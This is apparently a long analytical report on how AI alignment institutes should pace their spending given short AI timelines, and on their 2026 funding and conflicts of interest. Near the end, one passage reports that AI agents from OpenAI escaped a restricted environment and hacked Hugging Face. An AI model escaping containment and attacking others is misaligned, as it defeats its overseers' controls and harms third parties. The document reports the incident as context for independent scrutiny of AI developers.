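| 2040 | 5% | $8 million (5%) | $8 million (5%) |
| Five years away | 14% | $22 million (14%) | $15 million (9%) |
| Two years away | 35% | $56 million (35%) | $32 million (20%) |

These are starting rates. At 35%, the fund would spend about $48 million in the first year and shrink so quickly that its annual budget would fall to about $12 million after five years. With η at 2, adding money to an already large budget produces much less extra research, so it is better to spread the spending out over time.

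With a 5% return, a permanent endowment is the better choice in the model if the median is 14 or more years away, and Erdil's median is almost exactly at that threshold. A funder who shares Erdil's view could therefore defend the usual 5% payout, but one who agrees with the AI Futures Project could not.

Other recent forecasts are closer to the short end. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, which implies a hazard rate of about 41% per year.

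These people are forecasting different events, and a fund needs to estimate the date after which its research can no longer help. That date could come well before full automation if developers lose control of an AI system that does their research, or some time after it if people can still correct their mistakes. The AI Futures Project's figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a funder who thinks governments might impose one should use a lower hazard rate.

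The hazard rate is also unlikely to be constant. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself past any human expert, before 2029. A constant rate of 5% a year would imply about 10% by then. His estimate is consistent with a higher rate over the next two years, followed by a lower one if no explosion happens.

### How quickly the forecasts change

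The AI Futures Project revised its views repeatedly in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

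The group then shortened its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because METR, the testing organization, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly due to AI. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, which implies a hazard rate of about 29%. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, which implies a hazard rate of at least 60%.

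A fund that followed the formula with η at 1 would have had to double its budget in three months. No institute can hire and dismiss people that quickly. The speed of these revisions is also a reason not to rely entirely on the latest one, even if the evidence for it is good.

### What to do when the forecasters disagree

A funder who takes both Erdil and the AI Futures Project seriously might be tempted to average the two spending rates, 5% and 35%, and spend 20%. The model gives a much lower answer. When η is 1, the best rate is one divided by the expected number of years until AI arrives. That is about 2.9 years at a hazard rate of 35% and 20 years at 5%. With even odds on the two forecasts:

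expected wait = 0.5 × 2.9 + 0.5 × 20 = about 11.4 years

spending rate = 1 / 11.4 = about 9%, or $14 million a year

A funder who was 75% confident in the short forecast would spend 14%, or $22 million, a year. Even at 90% confidence, the rate would be only 22%. Spending too fast gives up many years of useful research if the long forecast is right, while spending too slowly can lose only about three years if the short forecast is right.

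This argument probably overstates the case for spending slowly. The model treats a year of research in 2038 as no less useful than one in 2027, but by 2038 many other funders may be paying for alignment research, or somebody may have solved the main problems. Both possibilities make this fund's late spending less valuable and justify a faster start.

The best spending rate also changes over time. If five years passed without advanced AI, the funder who began 75% confident in the short forecast should be only about 40% confident in it, and the best rate would then be below 8%. Uncertainty about timelines therefore supports a high budget at first and a lower one later.

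### The case for waiting

The formula is a version of a savings model that Frank Ramsey published in 1928, with the hazard rate as the discount rate. Philip Trammell, an economics researcher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has used such models to argue for patient philanthropy, or investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2020) introduced an interview with Trammell by saying that $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about $125,000 in a century.

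Most people prefer benefits now to later, so impatient donors tend to meet today's needs first. A patient donor can leave those needs to them and save for later. In one of Trammell's examples, a perfectly patient funder and an equally large funder about as impatient as most people support the same cause. The patient funder should wait about fifty years before starting to spend.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that recipients could invest the money and wait themselves. Poor people given $10 billion now could put it in an index fund for a century if they wanted to. The objection also suggests that patrons should give research institutes their capital outright, so that the researchers can choose when to spend it. They may notice a change in the field's needs before the patron does.

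The case for waiting depends on a low hazard rate. At 5% a year, the risk that AI arrives before the money is spent cancels the gain from a 5% return. At 35%, a dollar saved for five years loses more than three quarters of its expected value. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Trammell's reasoning could even support fast spending on AI safety. If most other funders are saving for a distant deadline, a funder who expects an early one should try to compensate by spending sooner.

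The case for spending slowly was stronger when forecasters expected human-level AI to arrive later. In an essay on how philanthropists should discount the future, the researcher Michael Dickens drew on expert surveys that implied a yearly chance of human-level AI between about 0.6% and 1.8%. Forecasts on the site Metaculus implied about 3%. If η is 1, a fund facing only those risks should spend 3% a year or less.

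Dickens also considered the risk that a donor loses the money or stops caring about the cause. Surveys suggested that about 10% of committed donors lose their commitment each year. Trammell very tentatively estimated the annual risk for institutions designed to last at half a percent, including the risk that a government seizes the money. If these figures are roughly right, a patron should transfer the capital to an institution early, even if the institution spends it slowly.

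### When leftover money still has value

In a separate model of AI timelines, Dickens dropped the assumption that money is worthless once AI arrives. In this model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. If they have paid for enough research when AI arrives, they can use the remaining money for other good causes; otherwise, everybody dies.

With a median AI arrival date around 2050, about three decades away when Dickens wrote, the model's recommended spending rate was at most 3% a year. With a median arrival ten years away, the recommended rate was 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that if AI had still not arrived. In an earlier version that gave leftover money no value, the recommended share was much larger each decade, and in some cases it was the entire fund at once.

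Which of the two versions applies depends on who is using the model. A philanthropist with a general fortune can spend leftover money on medicine or poverty, if such problems still exist. An institute that exists to do alignment research has much less use for leftover money. The institute should therefore spend its money faster than its patron spends the whole fortune, even if they agree about timelines.

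Dickens's figures are a poor guide to spending if the shortest forecasts are right, because the model has donors choose a budget only once a decade, which is too rarely to respond to a deadline two years away. It also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which would make fast spending look easier than it is.

### A model built for AI safety funders

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model. It assumes a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. AGI is their term for the advanced AI that sets the deadline.

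Each year the funder divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, both of which have diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces about 23% more research progress in a year, which corresponds to an η of 0.7 in the simple formula. Influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and half of it is gone in under three years, while research loses only about 3% of its value a year.

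Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The first improvements barely help, later ones help a great deal, and the last ones add little. A funder who is near the bottom of the curve and has plenty of time may do best to save for a large effort.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best schedule did than spending a constant 4% a year. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

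| Difficulty | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. Their most urgent scenario used a median forecast of 2030, which was eight years away in 2022, so it was much less urgent than the AI Futures Project's forecasts are now.

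They also found that the best schedule usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the investment returns, which would make the fund permanent. But they expected the fund's money to grow unusually fast, by 20% a year at first and slowing towards 8.5%, so a funder could spend heavily without touching the capital. The 4% policy is closer to how a real endowment spends. If AGI was likely by 2030, the best schedule did 12% to 39% better than that policy.

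In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, a funder with 10% more money had about a 5% better chance of success, and one with 50% more had a 22% better chance. Improving the spending schedule enough to raise the chance of success by 15% was therefore worth about as much as having a third more money.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says some of the estimates got as little as five minutes' thought. To estimate the starting money, Cook and Corlouer began with $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement and assumed that at least $4 billion of it would go to AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after they published.

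Trammell reviewed the model and thought the general approach was sound for a funder who controlled the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it also has to predict how the others will respond, which makes the problem one of game theory and can change the answer. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. This assumption is more plausible for funders who talk to each other than for a new patron with unusual views.

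Trammell also thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. One mistake involved what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a short period when funders know that AGI is about to arrive and can spend what they have left. The value of waiting for the alarm depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook answered that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error does not affect them. The error does cast doubt on the claim that being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month alarm would raise the chance of success by 36%.

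Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was how poorly it handled research that other people pay for. If governments and developers eventually do most alignment research, the fund's spending schedule matters less in the long scenarios.

The most useful result for a funder today may be in an appendix, which varies nearly all the inputs at random instead of choosing one set. The best constant spending rate there was only 4% to 6% a year. A two-stage schedule had a rate of about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples and used 2022 timelines, but they match the simple model's finding that uncertainty makes the best rate much lower than the most urgent scenario requires.

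In a later extension, Cook compared the effects of spending too slowly and too fast. A funder who had been nearly certain of medium timelines and switched to short ones could improve the outcome by 40% by adjusting its spending schedule. A funder who switched from short timelines to medium ones could improve it by 20% in the same way. On these assumptions, spending too slowly was the worse mistake, though spending too fast also did harm.

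### Hiring, investments and cheaper research

A fund can raise its budget overnight, but an institute can't find good researchers that fast. At $500,000 per person, including computing, $56 million a year would pay for 112 people. The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year, and Arc took four years to reach nine core investigators. Suppose a new alignment institute starts with 20 people and doubles in size every year, which would be very fast:

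$10 million + $20 million + $40 million + $80 million = $150 million over four years

The institute would spend almost as much in total as the $160 million fund had at the start, but only a fifteenth of that total in the first year. A funder with short timelines should therefore use much of the early money to fund existing groups or to buy computing for researchers who lack it.

The fund could also prepare for faster progress by holding shares in AI companies, which may rise as advanced AI approaches and give the fund more money when it needs it most. If $40 million of the $160 million were in such shares and they tripled, the fund would have $240 million. But an alignment institute that owned them would lose money when its findings damaged a developer, which would undermine its independence. The gain could also come too late for the fund to spend it. A broad index fund provides some of the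 same protection with a much weaker conflict of interest.

Automation might seem to favour waiting, since a dollar will buy more research when AI can do most of the work. The effect actually depends on η. Suppose the amount of research a dollar buys rises by 50% a year. In the formula, this has the same effect as adding 50 percentage points to r. With a hazard rate of 35%, the best spending rates change as follows:

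| η | Without automation | With each dollar buying 50% more research every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 48% | 26% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |

If returns diminish slowly, the fund should save more now so that it can buy much more research when research is cheaper. If they diminish quickly, a small amount of money will be enough later, so the fund can spend more now. Nobody has measured η, the rate at which returns diminish, for alignment research, so the prospect of cheaper research is not by itself a reason to wait.

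### Fast spending with a reserve

An institute also has to survive if forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are wrong. A $160 million fund that spent a fixed $56 million a year would run out in just over three years. If advanced AI were still a decade away at that point, the institute's researchers would disperse and someone would have to rebuild the group.

A mixed plan avoids most of this risk. The fund could use $100 million for a five-year budget of about $23 million a year, enough for 46 people at $500,000 each. That is close to the best spending rate for the funder who is 75% confident in the short forecast. The other $60 million would stay in a reserve and grow to about $77 million by the end of 2031.

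If AI had not arrived by then, the reserve could pay for about 20 people for ten years, or eight people permanently at a 5% payout. The institute would be much smaller, but it would keep its most experienced staff and could look for new funders. If clear signs of rapid progress appeared at the end of 2028, the institute could instead spend the reserve over 18 months, nearly tripling its yearly budget.

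The effect of that late money is uncertain. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling research spending during a fire alarm would speed up research by only about 4%, because the important work might take place inside secure laboratories where few outsiders could contribute. On the other hand, researchers would know much more about the AI system they were trying to make safe, and AI could do much of the work if there was enough computing to run it. An institute would need to arrange computing contracts and agreements with developers beforehand, because six months is too short to negotiate them and then do the research.

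The fund should set the conditions for releasing the reserve in advance. One condition could be an outside evaluator's estimate that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at a leading developer. The fund could release a third of the reserve at a time, so that at least $40 million would remain after a false alarm. It would need to hold the reserve in assets it could sell within weeks, unlike most of HHMI's endowment. An outside panel should decide when to release the money, as with the closure of a time-limited group.

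## How independent alignment institutes are paid for and organized in 2026

The $160 million fund in those examples is the same size as a grant that Coefficient Giving promised in 2026 to Resolution, an alignment institute that had launched in June under the name Sequent. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution will spend the money on research instead of investing it and spending only the returns, and it has no other funder yet. Other alignment groups also depend on grants, and much of the new money they hope for is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they study.

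### Resolution's directors and its single funder

Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how AI models develop. Geoffrey Irving was the Security Institute's chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. Colleagues from both organizations joined them, including members of the government team that ran The Alignment Project.

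Resolution wants to have good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that the system will behave well. Among other subjects, it studies debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers might prove that, under certain assumptions, enough training of this kind makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely. Resolution does not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but it plans experiments to bring actual training closer to what the proofs assume. It says that all its approaches could fail.

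Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley and others working remotely from cities such as London and Melbourne. A few research directors will each control the direction, hiring and culture of their own area. This resembles a Max Planck institute with several departments, but Resolution's directors report to Irving, and their funding is not guaranteed for the rest of their careers.

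Resolution's argument for one large organization is mostly about speed. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get only six exchanges. A large group can also spread the cost of strong computer security across many projects, and developers may demand such security before sharing unreleased models.

The founders considered joining an AI developer, which would have given them much easier access to models. They stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell". If they find only obstacles to alignment, they expect an independent institute to make it easier to say so loudly. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work would pull them toward the same approaches.

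Researchers who aren't employed by AI companies can still depend on them. Resolution intends to automate much of its research with commercial AI systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some of its grant will therefore presumably go to the developers as fees, and the pace of its work will depend on products they can change or withdraw.

Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. At the $500,000 per person used in earlier examples, the money would last as follows:

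40 staff: $20 million a year, so 5.4 years on the base grant or 8 years on the full sum

80 staff: $40 million a year, so 2.7 years or 4 years

Heavy use of AI could shorten these periods. The conditions reward growth, which gives managers a reason to hire quickly, but they don't tie the money to a particular method or result. The directors are freer in this respect than scientists at Ai2, whose funder reportedly moved to approving separate proposals. But Resolution is just as vulnerable to losing its main backer, and says it will look for a mix of funders once it has results.

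Resolution is meant to pass on a small part of the base grant to other alignment groups. Those groups will gain a second place to apply, but the money will still come from Coefficient.

### Two institutes built around mathematicians and cryptographers

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which launched in August 2026, has a looser design. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, both cryptographers, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. Their model is cryptography, where early ciphers were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI hopes to define safety for AI systems in a similar way, then design systems that satisfy the definitions.

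RESI, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, will do much of its work through working groups, and each group's leaders will decide how to run it. Possible subjects include incentives, legal mechanisms, and ways to verify an AI system's work. RESI also plans to host a steady flow of visitors from universities and AI developers.

Santa Fe is the older institute most like RESI, because both rely on visitors and study questions that cross disciplines. But RESI intends to test its ideas in real systems, which Santa Fe could seldom afford to do. Visitors from the developers could help with these tests because they know the newest models, but they may be unable to discuss their employers' confidential work.

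RESI takes public donations through a host charity, the Edward Charles Foundation. RESI's donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, lists two individual donors but no amounts. A host charity lets a new group accept tax-deductible gifts before it has its own charitable status. The host normally legally controls the money in the meantime, so RESI will need clear terms for leaving the host, as the Future of Humanity Institute's experience at Oxford suggests.

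A third institute, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, appeared in September. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner at the University of Toronto, co-founded it to draw leading mathematicians into the field. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million in funding 12 days after first speaking to him. The institute follows the Harnack principle of being built around one eminent scientist, although the Max Planck Society can take years to choose that scientist.

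The institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. This is less risky in mathematics than in most subjects, because other people, or software such as Lean, can check a proof. But neither can easily check whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI system, and an outside reviewer would be most useful for that.

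### Grants, reserves and the lack of endowments

No alignment research group is publicly known to fund itself from its own endowment. The closest case is the Future of Life Institute. Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. If the institute had sold it all at that value, a 5% payout would have provided about $33 million a year. But the institute mainly makes grants and runs campaigns, and it paused its fellowships despite its capital.

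The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, has a wider donor base than most institutes. It has had thousands of donors, according to its *Transparency and Financials*. Yet three of the contributors who have given at least $500,000 are Buterin and two anonymous Ethereum investors, so a fall in the Ethereum market could hurt all three at once.

Redwood Research is an established group that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double Coefficient's support for Epoch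 AI over the previous four years.

These are generous sums, but they fund only a few years of work. The table shows how large an endowment each group would need to sustain the same yearly funding permanently at a 5% payout. It assumes that Resolution receives its full grant and spends it over four years.

| Group | Commitment | Yearly amount | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $70 million over two years | $35 million | $700 million |
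| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | $23 million | $453 million |
| Resolution | $160 million | $40 million | $800 million |

Few alignment groups publish how much money they hold in reserve. A reserve of one year's spending would cost Redwood about $35 million, a twentieth of a full endowment, and would give it time to find another backer if Coefficient withdrew.

### Coefficient's larger and faster grants

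Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It says it is giving more because its leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expect other donors to arrive with a great deal of money, and want institutes to be large enough by then to use it well.

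The second reason is that an institute needs time to hire and plan. Coefficient therefore argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years. Arc's slow recruiting supports this.

Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Faster approval helps a new institute start before its founders take other jobs, but it gives fewer people a chance to spot a weak plan. In a field where experts disagree about methods, one or two grantmakers' opinions can decide which approaches get tens of millions of dollars.

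Coefficient's grantmakers also encourage groups to ask for larger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the equity that leading developers offer. It concedes that it may draw experienced researchers away from other new institutes, and it does not yet plan to hire people who need much training, so a bigger budget can move talent around the field without adding to it.

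### New wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the stake at about $130 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. One of its three programmes, AI Resilience, covers the safety of AI models. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

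The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says that model safety needs independent institutions as well as the companies' own work. But the foundation has the power to appoint OpenAI's board, so an institute that took its money to test OpenAI's models would be paid by the body that controls the company, whatever either side intended.

In October 2026, Anthropic proposed a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares. Its directors could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock market listing (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic puts the total, including employees' pledges, at roughly 20% of the company (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share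 Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*), or about $300 billion at the listing value of $1.5 trillion.

Little of this is available to an alignment institute yet. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reported that the fund needed shareholders' approval after the listing. As of October, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

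The fund may also do little for outside alignment research. It will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares will not pass to an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit and will stay inside the company. The announcement's main example of what the fund might address is AI's effect on workers. Alignment institutes can probably hope for more from Anthropic's founders and employees, who can give as individuals.

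Anthropic says about half of its employees already take part in a scheme that matches their donations, and some early staff could have their gifts matched three to one. Many hold the money in donor-advised funds, accounts to which a donor makes an irrevocable gift and then recommends grants. The money must go to charity, but no particular institute can count on receiving it.

### What a fall in share prices would do

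Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since trading began on November 19, after the company sold shares at $83 each. The price was around $86 on the second day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). It fell below $83 five days after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On December 4 it rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

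That one-day rise added about $12 billion to the value of the founders' pledges, twelve times the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year, and a one-day fall could remove as much. Donors would still have plenty left for alignment after an ordinary fall, because the whole field costs so little compared with the pledges. After a collapse they might not, especially if they had promised money to many causes and had to choose among them.

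The design of Anthropic's fund would make these swings larger. Suppose the baseline is the $1.5 trillion listing value, which makes the initial 5% worth $75 billion. If the company's value rose by half, the fund could hold 7% of $2.25 trillion, or about $158 billion. If it fell by half, the fund would hold 5% of $750 billion, or $37.5 billion.

The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It warns that if share prices fell, the budget for checking AI would shrink just as the case for checking it became stronger. Whether the case became stronger would depend on why share prices fell. Scrutiny would become more urgent after a serious accident, or during a price war that tempted developers to cut safety work, but alignment research might become less urgent if AI had stopped improving.

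Rapid progress would probably raise share prices instead. Donors' shares could then serve the same purpose as the AI investments discussed for a safety fund, without the institute owning any. But the institute would benefit only if the donors sold quickly and chose to give it the money.

### Influence on research, observed and feared

The other half of the dependence argument is that donors will prefer research that suits the company behind their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes an online commenter who expects donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". On this view, groups that test models or improve alignment would be well funded, while groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, would get little. Thousands of separate choices could have this effect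 without any donor giving an order.

Funders' preferences already affect which subjects grow. Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, finds that donors in this area are unusually focused on technical questions over social ones. This focus helps alignment research, which is largely technical, but it does not show that anyone has protected a company.

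There is much less evidence that donors protect AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might equally have refused because it thought a campaign for a pause would not work. Neither Transformer nor The Next Web identifies a research finding that a donor suppressed or softened, though such pressure would be hard to detect if researchers avoided awkward questions before applying for money.

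In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident with two METR researchers. Redwood's funder, Coefficient, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, not from OpenAI shares. The case shows that a philanthropic grant can support scrutiny of a developer, but not how a group would behave if its money came from the developer's shareholders.

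Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson, he and Tuna moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes one motive for favouring Anthropic, but if the nonprofit kept the shares, a rise in their price would still give it more to donate.

Research groups differ in whether they accept money from AI companies and the people who work there. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, including Google, though most of its income comes from grants and donations, according to its *support us* page. Three safety nonprofits, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees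 when Transformer asked in early 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such donations may make it difficult for a nonprofit to meet the requirement, so a group that expects to review Anthropic would be wise to decide in advance which gifts it will refuse.

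Transformer also has a conflict of interest, since Coefficient is its main funder, and it discloses this in the article. This is an example of how the same few funders support both the research and the journalism about it.

### Alexander Berger's reply

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended philanthropic funding to the news site Semafor by arguing that governments will not move as fast and that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also noted that government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have struggled to keep their staff. Irving, for example, left the British institute for Resolution. Berger sees donors as paying for work that benefits everyone until regulators are ready to do more.

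He also rejects the idea that Coefficient represents one developer, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." At a public discussion in July, he said that Coefficient might grow a great deal, but that he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant and saw plenty of room for other funders.

This is a good answer to why donors should pay for alignment research at all, but it is less helpful on what happens if AI shares collapse. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. His figure closely follows an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed $370 billion of charitable assets and a payout of 10% a year. At that payout rate, yearly giving would halve if the assets lost half their value. More funders would not solve this problem if most of them had made their money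 from the same two companies.

### Turning pledges into endowments early

Donors could reduce both risks by giving institutes capital now instead of yearly grants later. An institute that owned the shares could sell them, as HHMI's trustees sold Hughes Aircraft. Its budget would then depend on neither the donor's approval nor one company's share price.

Endowing Redwood, Epoch and Resolution at the yearly amounts in the table would take just under $2 billion, or less than 2% of the founders' pledges at the listing price. Donors do support permanent funding on a smaller scale. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which is not an alignment group, is raising £60 million to support its researchers "in perpetuity". The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo made the first pledge, of £20 million, according to Research Professional News' *Crypto billionaire’s £20m pledge ‘counters lacklustre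 science funding’* (2026).

Some donors will be reluctant to sell early. Before the listing, buyers reportedly had trouble finding Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares, because many thought the company was worth more. Suppose an institute received $600 million in shares and sold them at once. It would miss a gain of $1.2 billion if the price then tripled, but avoid a loss of $300 million if the price halved. At a 5% payout, that loss would have cut its annual budget from $30 million to $15 million. An institute with salaries to pay has more reason to avoid the loss than to pursue the gain, and donors who want to bet on Anthropic can do so with the shares they keep.

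Short AI timelines are a better objection to a permanent endowment, because they favour spending the capital. But an institute can own a fund that it plans to spend down. Ten years of a $30 million budget would cost about $232 million up front if the unspent money earned 5% a year above inflation, compared with $600 million for a permanent endowment. Either gift would protect the institute from its donor for a decade, and the smaller one would leave $368 million for other alignment groups.
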